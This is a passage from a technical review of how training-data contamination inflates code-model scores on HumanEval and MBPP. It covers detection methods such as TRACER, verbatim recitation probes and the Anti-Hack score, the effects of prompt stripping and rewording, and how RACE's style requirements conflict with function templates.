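If the 104 problems were as hard as the rest, StarCoderBase would have solved 33.8% of them unaided, and the inflation would be 0.208 × (71.2 − 33.8), or 7.8 points. If it would have solved none of them unaided, the inflation would be 14.8 points. The true figure is probably in between, which would mean that roughly a fifth to a third of StarCoderBase's MBPP score came from having seen the solutions.

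The same comparison doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems seen in The Pile were also in The Stack. CodeGen-NL solved 60% of the 20 seen problems and 8.3% of the others. The gap could be due to recall, but the seen problems could also be easier, and the study has no model trained without them for comparison.

### Grading how closely two tasks overlap

Text and program searches both give a yes-or-no result, even though training tasks resemble benchmark tasks to very different degrees. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) compares task descriptions and sorts each pair into one of four categories.

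| Label | Benchmark task | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | return the largest number in a list | find the largest number in an array |
| Nearly identical | return the largest number in a list | return the largest number and its position |
| Shared logic | return the longest string, breaking ties alphabetically | print the longest string |
| Unrelated | reverse a string | find the shortest path in a graph |

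TRACER first has a language model rewrite all descriptions in a common style. It then compares their embeddings, dropping pairs with a similarity of 0.6 or less and treating pairs at 0.9 or more as identical. A language model labels the pairs in between. Finally, TRACER discards tasks that a single built-in function could solve.

HumanEval/61 requires a function that checks whether the brackets in a string match, and the Magicoder training set includes a task to write a function called `valid_parentheses`. The two descriptions share little wording, but TRACER marks the tasks as functionally identical.

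Two of the researchers hand-labeled 540 pairs drawn from three benchmarks and three training sets. With GPT-5 as its language model, TRACER reached an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means no mistakes. When the team reduced the labels to related or unrelated, TRACER found 91% of the related pairs. Riddell's program-similarity method found 57%, and a language-model detector from *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* found 17%.

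The comparison somewhat exaggerates TRACER's lead. Di and colleagues counted pairs with shared logic as contamination, and these make up 128 of the 265 related pairs. But a model that learns to find the longest string in one exercise and uses the idea in another has generalized, which is what a benchmark is supposed to reward. Riddell's method was also built for a different purpose, finding copied solutions in huge collections of raw code.

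TRACER reads only the descriptions, so it can overlook a leak that shows up only in the code. It removes basic tasks to prevent false alarms, but this could hide real leaks in MBPP, where many problems are basic. It also needs access to the training data, which most developers don't publish.

### Getting a model to recite the test set

If the training data is secret, researchers can still look for traces of it in the model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, does this for four recent base models. For HumanEval, the prompt contains three solved problems followed by one unsolved problem. The evaluation software normally stops the model once it has answered, but the researchers turned off every stopping rule and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). They then compared what it wrote with the test problems that weren't already in the prompt.

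A HumanEval problem counts as leaked only if the model writes out the whole prompt, including the examples, and the benchmark's reference solution. The researchers ignore differences in capitalization and spacing but nothing else, so a correct solution that renames a variable or solves the problem differently doesn't match. For MBPP, the model must reproduce the description, all three visible tests and the reference solution.

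A match under this rule is very hard to explain without exposure to the benchmark. Two of the models reproduced a misspelling in HumanEval/67, "examble". Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced HumanEval/67 to 70 in order, which suggests that its training data included the whole dataset rather than scattered copies of individual problems.

The table gives two leak rates for each model and benchmark, in percent. The first is the share of problems whose prompt (for MBPP, the description) the model recited. The second is the share that count as leaked under the strict rule.

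| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 98.2 / 96.3 | 98.8 / 6.1 | 25.4 / 9.2 | 44.7 / 7.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 78.0 / 73.8 | 72.0 / 7.9 | 2.8 / 0.4 | 4.2 / 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.0 / 9.1 | 23.2 / 2.4 | 1.4 / 0.0 | 3.2 / 0.3 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 18.9 / 6.7 | 17.7 / 2.4 | 3.8 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 |

HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval, but ERNIE's strict rate falls from 96.3% to 6.1% because Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions, and the strict rule accepts only the version that belongs to the dataset being tested. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the prompts but evidently continued most of them with the original solutions, so the lower rate doesn't show that HumanEval+ is safer. The strict rate drops similarly from 44.7% on MBPP to 7.4% on MBPP+.

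MBPP's low recitation rates are partly a result of how the test was run. The researchers allowed only 256 tokens per MBPP question and ran each question once, while HumanEval questions got 1,024 tokens and four attempts. After answering an MBPP question, a model had little room left to recite another. MBPP+ questions got 1,024 tokens, and ERNIE recited 44.7% of their descriptions, compared with 25.4% for MBPP, even though MBPP+ is made up of MBPP problems. The other three models recited less than 5% of the MBPP+ descriptions, so they probably did memorize less of MBPP than of HumanEval.

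A low match rate is also weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. The researchers acknowledge that finding no matches does not establish that the training data excluded the benchmark. A model may have memorized a problem well enough to solve it without reproducing it in this set-up.

### The Anti-Hack score

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also proposes a corrected score called Anti-Hack. It is computed from a normal benchmark run by counting every leaked problem as wrong, even if the model solved it, and dividing the remaining correct answers by the original number of problems. In the notation of the inflation formula, Anti-Hack equals the normal score minus *c* × *r*.

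ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems, scoring 100.00. The researchers had found that 158 of them were leaked, which leaves 6 correct answers out of 164, or a score of 3.66.

ERNIE's Anti-Hack score of 3.66% is a lower bound on the share of HumanEval it can solve, and its normal score is an upper bound. The Anti-Hack score assumes that *a* is zero, meaning that the model could not have solved any leaked problem on its own. But many HumanEval problems are easy, and a capable base model would surely solve a good number of them without help. ERNIE solved all 6 of the problems that it didn't recite in full.

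| Base model | HumanEval | Anti-Hack | HumanEval+ | Anti-Hack | MBPP | Anti-Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 100.00 | 3.66 | 84.76 | 78.66 | 92.60 | 83.60 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 98.78 | 25.76 | 84.60 | 76.68 | 77.40 | 77.00 |
| Hy3-preview | 88.72 | 82.62 | 77.74 | 75.30 | 75.40 | 75.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.37 | 67.84 | 70.73 | 68.29 | 72.20 | 72.20 |

The lower bound holds only if the researchers detected every leak. On HumanEval+, the strict rule misses ERNIE's recited solutions, so the model keeps a score of 78.66, compared with 3.66 on the same problems under the original name. If reciting the prompt alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's HumanEval+ score falls to 1.22. Anti-Hack scores should therefore be quoted with the matching rule that produced them.

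### Whether leaks change the ranking of models

If contamination raised every model's score by about the same amount, researchers could still use HumanEval and MBPP to rank models. Riddell and colleagues and Matton and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about this.

Riddell and colleagues found that their three models stayed in the same order after they removed the seen problems. This was not a demanding test, because StarCoderBase led the other two by at least 15 points on each benchmark, so even a large correction would have left it in front. Pythia and CodeGen-NL had both trained on The Pile, so they lost the same problems. The researchers say that a general conclusion may need more models. Removing every MBPP problem with a match above 80 did reduce StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia, from 23.8 to 13.9 points.

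Matton and colleagues compared the rankings of 28 models on HumanEval and LBPP. For LBPP, they asked people with competitive programming experience to write problems that a strong in-house model could not solve. The writers could draw on textbooks that were not freely available online but could not copy an exercise. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or unclear, which left 161 problems.

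Many models ranked differently on LBPP than on HumanEval. Mistral Large fell from first to fifth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, falling from 8th to 14th.

Most of these changes may have nothing to do with contamination. The seven models that ranked 8th to 14th on HumanEval all scored between 73% and 77%, a difference of about seven problems. Models that close together would often swap places on any two benchmarks of this size, even if neither had leaked. The LBPP problems are also harder by design, and some models may do better on hard problems than others. The researchers chose these problems partly because one model had failed on them, which could put similar models at a disadvantage.

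Mistral Large's result is harder to attribute to chance. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4 points on HumanEval and lost to it by 14 on LBPP. The reversal could come from overfitting to HumanEval or from a weakness on difficult problems, and this comparison isn't enough to determine which.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE falls from first of four models to last when leaked problems count as wrong, with its average score across 20 benchmarks dropping from 85.17 to 68.55. Much of this change comes from the penalty itself, which takes the most points from the models that recite the most. On HumanEval+ and MBPP, where the strict rule finds few leaks, the order of the four models does not change.

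The study makes a more convincing case for a narrower claim, that contamination can't be assumed to help all models equally. The share of HumanEval that models can recite ranges from 6.7% to 96.3% under the strict rule. If a model's uncontaminated score lies between its Anti-Hack score and its normal score, then on HumanEval Hy3-preview's is between 82.62 and 88.72, and DeepSeek's is between 67.84 and 76.37. Those ranges don't overlap, so Hy3-preview ranks above DeepSeek unless undetected leaks helped it much more. ERNIE's range is 3.66 to 100 and MiMo's is 25.76 to 98.78, so either could be the best or the worst of the four.

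## Whether changing the prompt stops a model from recalling the answer

ERNIE reproduced most of HumanEval when prompted with a few of its problems in their original layout. Most of the evidence suggests that much of a model's recall doesn't depend on the layout, so dropping it and giving the model only the task description would probably leave much of that recall in place.

### Why a matching opening brings back the rest

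Language models are trained to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. In copies of HumanEval on GitHub, each problem's signature and docstring come before its solution. A model trained on many such copies therefore gives the published solution a high probability after that exact signature and docstring. The standard HumanEval prompt consists of the same signature and docstring, so a base model trained on these copies only has to continue a text it has already seen.

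Changing the opening of the prompt makes the memorized continuation less likely, but the model may have learned the answer in other ways. For example, HumanEval's `is_happy` function checks whether a string has at least three letters and every three consecutive letters are distinct.

| What the model learned | Training text that teaches it | What triggers it | Can stripping break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
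| The exact text | copies of the HumanEval file | the same opening, nearly word for word | partly |
| The link from the task to its solution | reworded or translated versions of `is_happy` with a solution | any clear statement of the rule | no |
| Practice on equivalent tasks | other exercises that check every group of three neighbors | any task of that kind | no |

Stripping parts of a prompt only partly prevents exact-text recall, because the description usually keeps its original wording. For example, an MBPP prompt without its asserts still contains a sentence that appears word for word in the public MBPP file. Removing that cue too requires rewording the description.

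A bare description can also be more familiar to a model than the full prompt, because many training exercises for chat models are plain requests with no signature. For example, one MBPP description asks for a function to find the perimeter of a square, and Matton and colleagues found the evol-instruct prompt "Calculate the perimeter of a square". Without its tests, the MBPP prompt looks more like that training exercise. Di and colleagues rely on this effect in TRACER, which reduces HumanEval's bracket-matching prompt to one plain sentence before comparing it with training tasks.

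### Recall from part of a prompt

Matton and colleagues gave a commercial model HumanEval prompts that stopped before fully specifying the task and asked it to continue. They report that the result exactly matched the reference solution. In the four examples they print, however, the model mostly filled in the missing task description, sometimes incorrectly.

| Function | Prompt stops at | Missing rule | Model's version |
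|---|---|---|---|
| `is_happy` | "check if the str" | at least three letters, every three consecutive letters distinct | the same rule |
| `count_upper` | "count the number of" | uppercase vowels at even positions | uppercase vowels anywhere |
| `any_int` | "Return true i" | one number is the sum of the other two, and all are integers | the sum rule only |
| `order_by_points` | "in ascending order according" | sort by digit sum, then by original position | the same rule, slightly reworded |

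The `is_happy` completion is very hard to explain as a guess, since nothing in the prompt defines a happy string. The others are weaker evidence. For example, breaking ties by original position is a common choice in sorting, and the `count_upper` prompt stated that the instruction came from HumanEval. Matton and colleagues don't say how many prompts they tried, so the examples show that this kind of recall happens but not how often.

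All four prompts kept the signature but lost part of the description. Stripping removes the signature and keeps the description, so we can't tell from the probe whether the model would have recalled these problems from their descriptions alone.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* gives two reasons to be careful with such tests. A model may complete a prompt it never saw in training, and a model trained on reworded versions of a problem won't reproduce the original wording.

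In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues address both problems by running the code and comparing two models. They took functions from the training data of four open models and gave each model a function's signature and up to 250 tokens of preceding code, without the docstring. A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs. They counted a function as memorized if at least 80% of the results matched, the model's text differed substantially from the original, and a reference model that had not trained on that data failed the same test.

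Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met these conditions. In one case, the model completely reorganized the code but reproduced the original function's fixed values for particular cities. For the largest model, OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the researchers flagged by running the code.

The Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in this way averaged 83 semantically similar variants in its training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. This kind of memory seems to build up from many versions of the same logic, and HumanEval problems also exist in many versions. The reference models were mostly earlier checkpoints, so some of the difference may come from the later models being better at coding in general.

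*E2E-SWE* (2026) suggests that current models can recall code without a HumanEval-style template. It gives coding agents a written specification, asks them to build a whole codebase, and measures how many 12-token runs the result shares with the public repository behind each task. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. Eight other models never did, so the specification alone doesn't force that much overlap. Codebases with a large overlap often still didn't work.

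*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in public projects. Human experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, from broad to specific, and checked whether the model produced details they had not yet given. Every model showed leakage on more than 65% of the bugs. That figure includes naming the affected file, which a model familiar with the project might work out. The stricter figure, which counts only recall of the actual fix or test details, was above 18% for every model.

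### Training on reworded problems

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that a model can still connect a task to its solution when the wording changes. The study used a strong model to reword HumanEval's prompts and vary the naming and implementation of the solutions. It also translated the problems into five other programming languages. It then trained CodeLlama models on these versions and measured their pass@1, in percent, on the original benchmark.

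| Training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| no extra training | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval itself | 100 | 100 |
| reworded HumanEval in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval in five other languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |
| HumanEval in C | 45.7 | 48.2 |

Training on reworded Python problems, whose wording did not match the test prompts, gave the smaller model about half the gain it got from training on the original text, and gave the larger model about 70% of its corresponding gain. Both models trained on the whole test set, which is much more exposure than accidental contamination would normally cause, so their scores show a possible effect of contamination, not a typical one.

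*RustMizan* (2026) deliberately trained models on test programs from a benchmark of security flaws in Rust code, then tested them on altered versions. The milder alterations removed up to 71.2 points of the inflation in the models' scores for locating the faulty lines, but the contaminated Qwen models remained good at detecting whether a program had a flaw. Changing the text may therefore disrupt recall of precise details more than recall of a simple answer. However, this task differs from writing a function, and the programs changed along with the prompts.

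Practice on equivalent tasks is harder to separate from real skill. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found at least one exercise for every MBPP problem that would teach a model how to solve it. An MBPP task to flatten a nested list, for example, has a counterpart with a different function name, wording and algorithm. Seven standard filtering methods combined, including those that several AI companies have published, removed only 0.57% of these exercises.

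Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MBPP and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval. They trained it on the original problems in one run and on rewritten equivalents in another. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for both. The scores below are percentages, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

| Fine-tuning data | Trained half of MBPP | Other half of MBPP | HumanEval |
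|---|---|---|---|
| none | n/a | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| original problems | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| rewritten equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| similar exercises, not equivalents | n/a | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on the original problems mainly improved results on those same problems. Training on the rewritten equivalents helped less on that half of MBPP but seems to have helped on problems the model had not trained on, including HumanEval. With errors of this size, the 7-point rise on the other half of MBPP could be noise, but the 12-point rise on HumanEval is more convincing.

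Spiesberger and colleagues treat gains on one benchmark from training on another as a confound, but they concede that the gain on HumanEval was an exception, since in their other results training on one benchmark did not help with related ones. A model that improves on a second benchmark after practicing basic exercises may have learned some basic programming. In either case, the benefit isn't tied to any prompt, so changing the prompt can't remove it.

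### Changing the words and changing the problem

If recall depends on exact wording, small edits to the prompt should make a model's code less like the reference solution. Siddiq and colleagues tested this with the HumanEval prompts they had repaired. They used NiCad, a tool that finds copied code, to compare programs from five models with the reference solutions. NiCad sorts matches into three types. Type 1 matches may differ only in layout and comments, type 2 matches may also differ in names and constants, and type 3 matches may also differ in some statements. The count for each type includes matches of the stricter types.

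| Model | Prompts | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | original | 4 | 11 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | repaired | 3 | 11 | 42 |
| CodeGen-2.5 (temperature 0.2) | original | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| CodeGen-2.5 (temperature 0.2) | repaired | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| StarCoder (temperature 0.8) | original | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| StarCoder (temperature 0.8) | repaired | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the repaired prompts produced the same number of matches or fewer. That is true of CodeGen-2.5, but GPT-3.5's type 3 matches rose from 32 to 42, and all three of StarCoder's counts increased. The repairs were also minor, correcting spelling, documentation style and a few names but leaving the template in place.

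The match counts are a poor measure of contamination. NiCad can't detect matches shorter than five lines, so it misses short solutions. It could also match similar code that two programmers wrote independently for an easy problem. Siddiq et al. take the near absence of matches to confirm that StarCoder's training data, The Stack, contains no HumanEval problems, but Riddell et al. found 31 HumanEval solutions in the same dataset.

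A better test keeps the prompt close to the original but changes the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in each MBPP+ reference solution, then edit the description to match while keeping as much of the original wording as possible. The function's inputs stayed the same. A model that relies on recall should tend to write the old solution, which is now wrong. Four programmers reviewed the new tasks without seeing any model's results. They judged 91% to be about as hard as the originals, with the rest split almost evenly between harder and easier.

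Zhang and colleagues measure the damage as the relative accuracy drop:

$$\text{drop} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{score on rewritten tasks}}{\text{score on original tasks}}\right)$$

On MBPP+, the average drop was 0.118, so models lost about 12% of their original score. As a control, GPT-5 reworded the original prompts without changing the task, signature or tests. The average drop was then 0.000, and because the formula counts any improvement as zero, practically no model did worse on the reworded prompts. On BigCodeBench, the drops were 0.459 for changed logic and 0.054 for rewording.

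New wording alone therefore did not lower these models' scores on MBPP+. They may have recognized the reworded tasks, or they may have been able to solve them without recall. The larger models also did well when the logic changed. On MBPP+, Llama 3.1 70B's score did not drop, and Llama 4 Maverick's dropped 3%. Zhang and colleagues caution that their measure shows a failure to adapt and can't establish whether a task was in the training data.

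Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, found a similar improvement over time on a different task. They asked ten models to predict a program's output after one small change to its code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. Older models often gave the output of the original program. The reasoning models QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini rarely did, and they were nearly always right on common list functions. When shown both versions of these functions and asked which they were more confident about, all ten models preferred the original. The newest models therefore still favor familiar code, but this preference rarely changes their answers. Predicting the output of a visible program leaves less room for recall than writing one, so this result may not fully apply to HumanEval.

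### RACE's contamination experiment

Another approach keeps the task the same but adds a requirement that a memorized solution is unlikely to meet, such as a naming style or a limit on line length. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces the RACE benchmark, which is built around such requirements, and argues that the benchmark resists contamination.

To test this, they deliberately contaminated a model. They chose the 7-billion-parameter StarCoderBase because its developers had removed HumanEval and MBPP from its training data, and the other two benchmarks, ClassEval and a set of LeetCode problems, were too recent to be included. They first trained it on general coding instructions for three epochs (passes through the data). They then trained one copy for ten epochs on the test problems of all four benchmarks, and trained another on the same number of randomly chosen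 exercises from Magicoder's training set.

Each cell shows the clean model's score, then the contaminated model's.

| Test | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 6 epochs | 8 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 22.0 / 40.9 | 23.8 / 62.2 | 20.1 / 89.6 | 22.0 / 95.7 | 22.6 / 97.6 |
| MBPP+ | 35.7 / 52.4 | 36.8 / 77.2 | 33.1 / 91.5 | 32.3 / 98.1 | 33.1 / 98.4 |
| ClassEval | 14.0 / 22.0 | 11.0 / 46.0 | 13.0 / 74.0 | 14.0 / 86.0 | 13.0 / 89.0 |
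| LeetCode | 3.9 / 3.9 | 7.8 / 20.0 | 6.1 / 70.0 | 7.2 / 95.6 | 7.2 / 97.8 |
| RACE overall score | 20.3 / 15.6 | 18.8 / 20.7 | 19.3 / 35.8 | 19.8 / 42.9 | 19.1 / 43.8 |

By epoch 8, the contaminated model solved more than 85% of the problems in every original benchmark. Its RACE score rose more slowly but still more than doubled, to 43.8. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much stronger model, scored 43.6 on RACE, so contamination was enough to make a weak model look about as strong.

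Most of the rise comes from plain accuracy on the same four benchmarks, without added requirements. This is one of the four parts that RACE averages into its overall score. At epoch 10, it averages 95.7% for the contaminated model and 19.0% for the clean one, which accounts for about 19 of the 24.7 points between their overall scores. The other three parts, which cover readability, maintainability and efficiency, average about 26.5 for the contaminated model and 19.1 for the clean one.

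The instruction-following rate, the share of programs that meet an added requirement whether or not they are correct, fell. At epoch 10, the contaminated model's rate was 10.0 points below the clean model's. After one epoch of training on the test problems, the share of programs with the requested comments dropped from 47% to 2.4%. The rates for naming style and code length fell at first, then partly recovered.

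Zheng and colleagues conclude that contamination teaches a model to reproduce the data without helping it follow instructions. That is a reasonable reading, but the clean model trained on varied instructions, while the contaminated one trained on a narrow set of benchmark solutions, probably with few comments. The contaminated model may have learned to write uncommented code in general, which would lower its rate even on problems it had never seen.

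The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of stripping, because Zheng and colleagues didn't test the same contaminated model on the same problems with and without the template. Their results show that added requirements can expose some kinds of memorization, and that a combined score that includes plain accuracy can hide it.

### Lost recall or lost information

A model's score can fall after an evaluator strips or rewords a prompt because the model had been relying on memory, or because the old prompt contained information that the model needed. For example, a model that has never seen MBPP would do worse on `smallest_missing` without its asserts, because the description doesn't say that the function takes three arguments. Either explanation could also account for the lower scores that Mouselinos and colleagues found when they hid function names.

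*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) changed between 20% and 25% of each test sample on average. It acknowledges that the altered samples may still be too close to the originals to count as unseen, and that the changes may make the tasks harder or easier. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) treats sensitivity to small prompt changes as a sign of memorization in eight code models. Median sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 for writing code and 0.4 to 0.7 for writing tests, which the paper attributes to test-writing being more demanding. If difficulty alone can affect sensitivity that much, a sensitive model hasn't necessarily memorized anything.

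A comparison with an uncontaminated model would help to separate the two explanations. Let *F* be a model's score with the full template and *S* its score on the stripped prompt. Then

$$\text{loss due to recall} \approx (F_{\text{contaminated}} - S_{\text{contaminated}}) - (F_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{clean}})$$

The clean model's drop in score estimates how much the information in the template helped. If stripping the template lowers the contaminated model's score by 20 points and the clean model's by 12, about 8 points of the contaminated model's drop come from lost recall. The two models should be the same apart from the contamination, as in the RACE experiment. The estimate is still rough, because a model that has memorized a problem may not need the information in the template. In that case, missing information accounts for less than 12 points of the contaminated model's drop, and lost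 recall accounts for more than 8.

Without such a comparison, a stable score is also ambiguous. The model may be able to solve the problems without recall, or it may recognize them from their descriptions. Stripping removes any tests printed in the prompt and stops a base model from continuing a memorized file, especially if the evaluator also rewords the description. It does little to stop a model from recalling a solution it learned from reworded copies. To test for this kind of recall, an evaluator has to change what counts as a correct answer, as Zhang and colleagues did, or use new problems.

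## When the template contradicts the code quality being tested

Dropping the template does little to stop a model from recalling reworded problems, but it lets evaluators measure qualities that the template would otherwise determine, such as naming style.

### A request for camelCase

The signature in HumanEval/0 names the function `has_close_elements`, in Python's usual snake_case. An evaluator might add an instruction to use camelCase for function names and check whether the answer follows it. The tests still call `has_close_elements`, so even if the logic is correct, renaming the function to `hasCloseElements` passes the naming check but fails the tests, while keeping the original name does the reverse.

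| What the model writes | Tests | Naming check |
|---|---|---|
| `has_close_elements`, unchanged | pass | fail |
| `hasCloseElements` only | fail, because the function the tests call doesn't exist | pass |
| `hasCloseElements`, plus a wrapper function with the old name | pass | fail if every function must comply |
| `hasCloseElements`, plus the line `has_close_elements = hasCloseElements` | pass | pass if the check reads only function definitions |

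The version with a wrapper looks like this:

```python
def hasCloseElements(numbers, threshold):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return any(b - a < threshold for a, b in zip(ordered, ordered[1:]))

def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    return hasCloseElements(numbers, threshold)
```

Only the wrapper and the one-line alias can satisfy both checks, and only if the naming check is lenient. Both solutions also require the model to guess that hidden tests will call the old name, which has little to do with following a style guide. A developer who asked for camelCase would probably see the leftover snake_case name as a mistake.

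A base model can't add a separate helper function, because it starts writing after the signature and Chen and colleagues' stopping rule cuts off any second function.

If the evaluator asks for snake_case instead, every model that leaves the signature alone complies, including one that ignores the instruction.

Variable names cause less trouble, because the tests for HumanEval/0 pass arguments by position and don't depend on parameter names. But a request for camelCase variables may test very little there. The parameters `numbers` and `threshold`, and the variables `elem` and `distance` in the reference solution, are all single lowercase words, which fit both camelCase and snake_case. In HumanEval/1, however, the signature includes the parameter `paren_string`, which a base model can't change, so a strict check of variable names would fail every answer.

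### Docstrings and length limits

A request to give each function a docstring is redundant on HumanEval, where the prompt already contains one. For a base model, every answer passes if the evaluator checks the prompt and continuation together, and nearly every answer fails if it checks only the continuation. A chat model that rewrites the function may copy the docstring or leave it out because the user already has it, and it's debatable whether leaving it out breaks the instruction. The standard MBPP prompt has no docstring, so the request is a real test there.

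Length limits can conflict with the template even when the model's own code is short. Suppose the evaluator wants every line to have fewer than 60 characters and every function to have fewer than 20 lines. The signature of HumanEval/0 has 71 characters, and the first line of its docstring has 88, including the indentation. A model that copies the template therefore breaks the line-length limit twice before writing any code. The signature and docstring also take up 8 of the 19 lines allowed.

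The model could comply by splitting the signature over several lines and rewrapping the docstring. It could also delete the docstring, so a check meant to reward readable code would reward removing documentation. If the prompt also tells the model not to modify the provided code, as some HumanEval prompts do, it can't comply.

### How RACE sets its requirements

RACE, the benchmark used in the contamination experiment with StarCoderBase, avoids these conflicts on HumanEval+ by removing the template. Zheng and colleagues built it to score code on readability, maintainability, correctness and efficiency. They argue that the qualities other than correctness depend on what the user wants, since one project may require camelCase and another snake_case. RACE therefore states a requirement in the prompt and checks whether the code meets it.

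| Dimension | Requirement added to the task | Source of tasks | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | none | HumanEval+, MBPP+, ClassEval, LeetCode | 923 |
| Readability | camelCase or snake_case, for functions, variables or both | HumanEval+ | 984 |
| Readability | lines under 60, 70 or 79 characters and functions under 20, 30 or 40 lines | HumanEval+ | 492 |
| Readability | a docstring for each function, or a comment for each line | HumanEval+ | 328 |
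| Maintainability | good maintainability in general | ClassEval | 100 |
| Maintainability | exactly one, two or three functions | LeetCode | 540 |
| Efficiency | a stated time complexity, space complexity or both | LeetCode | 101 |

For readability, a checking program parses each answer into an abstract syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure, and combines this with simple rules to inspect names, lengths and comments. This gives an instruction-following rate. RACE's main readability figure is stricter and counts only programs that are both correct and compliant:

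$$\text{combined rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\text{program } i \text{ passes all tests}] \times [\text{program } i \text{ meets the requirement}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The readability score is the average of the combined rates for naming, length and comments.

When RACE tests only correctness, its prompt consists of "Please generate the Python code to solve the following problem", the heading "Problem:" and the task description. To test naming, RACE adds an instruction to the first sentence, such as "and use camel case for function names". On HumanEval/0, the model would see the task description but no function signature that contradicts this instruction.

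### The two reasons for stripping

Zheng and colleagues extract the bare description from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to avoid conflicts between the function template and the readability requirements. They also want to reduce the effect of possible data leakage, which they say makes the benchmark harder.

The conflict argument is convincing for HumanEval+, but it doesn't explain the change to MBPP+. RACE uses MBPP+ only to measure correctness and adds no style requirements that the template could contradict.

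The remaining reason to strip MBPP+ prompts is leakage. Stripping hides the grading asserts but does little about contamination. The added difficulty is also a mixed benefit, because tasks like `smallest_missing` become harder mainly because the prompt leaves out information.

### What the naming test found

The table shows how often, in percent, six of the models followed RACE's naming requirements on HumanEval+. The last column is the combined rate for code that uses camelCase throughout.

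| Model | camelCase, all names | camelCase, functions | camelCase, variables | snake_case, all names | Correct and camelCase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2 | 98.8 | 90.9 | 97.0 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.6 | 98.8 | 90.2 | 97.6 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.4 | 97.6 | 90.2 | 57.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7 | 86.6 | 95.1 | 98.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17.1 | 36.0 | 40.9 | 97.6 | 14.6 |
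| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 2.4 | 5.5 | 43.9 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

Of the 27 models with naming results, 26 complied with the snake_case request more than 92% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that most models have a built-in preference for the style that dominates their training data and struggle to depart from it. The camelCase results support this, but the snake_case results are almost no use for measuring whether models follow instructions. CodeLlama 7B seems to write snake_case function names whatever the prompt asks for, and it still scores 98.2%.

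This also affects RACE's naming score, which averages six requests, three of them for snake_case. A model that always writes snake_case gets full credit for half of them. CodeLlama's programs were correct 31.5% of the time across the six requests, and its naming score was 17.8%, a little over half of that.

The camelCase requests reveal differences between models that correctness alone doesn't show. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved the same share of problems with no requirement, but GPT-4o-mini was more than twice as likely to write correct code in camelCase. Llama 3 8B solved far fewer problems than either, but it wrote correct camelCase code more often than both.

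GPT-4o-mini complied with both the function and variable instructions only 42.7% of the time, which is oddly low. It complied 86.6% of the time for functions and 95.1% for variables, so one would expect it to manage both about 82% of the time. It may have applied the longer instruction to only some of the names.

Llama 3 8B appears to follow camelCase, the unusual convention, better than snake_case, the usual one. But its share of correct programs also fell, from 49.4% when asked for camelCase to 31.7% when asked for snake_case. A naming convention is unlikely to make problems that much harder, so some of its answers may have been in a format the grading software couldn't read.

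### What a retained template would have done

RACE asked for camelCase function names without a template, and GPT-4o wrote correct and compliant code 83.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 31.1% and CodeLlama 7B 0.0%. If RACE had kept the signatures and let the tests call the original names, nearly every program would have failed either the tests or the naming check, so all three models would have scored close to zero. The exceptions would have been wrappers and single-word names such as `longest`. For snake_case function names, each model's rate of correct and compliant code would have been about the same as its accuracy.

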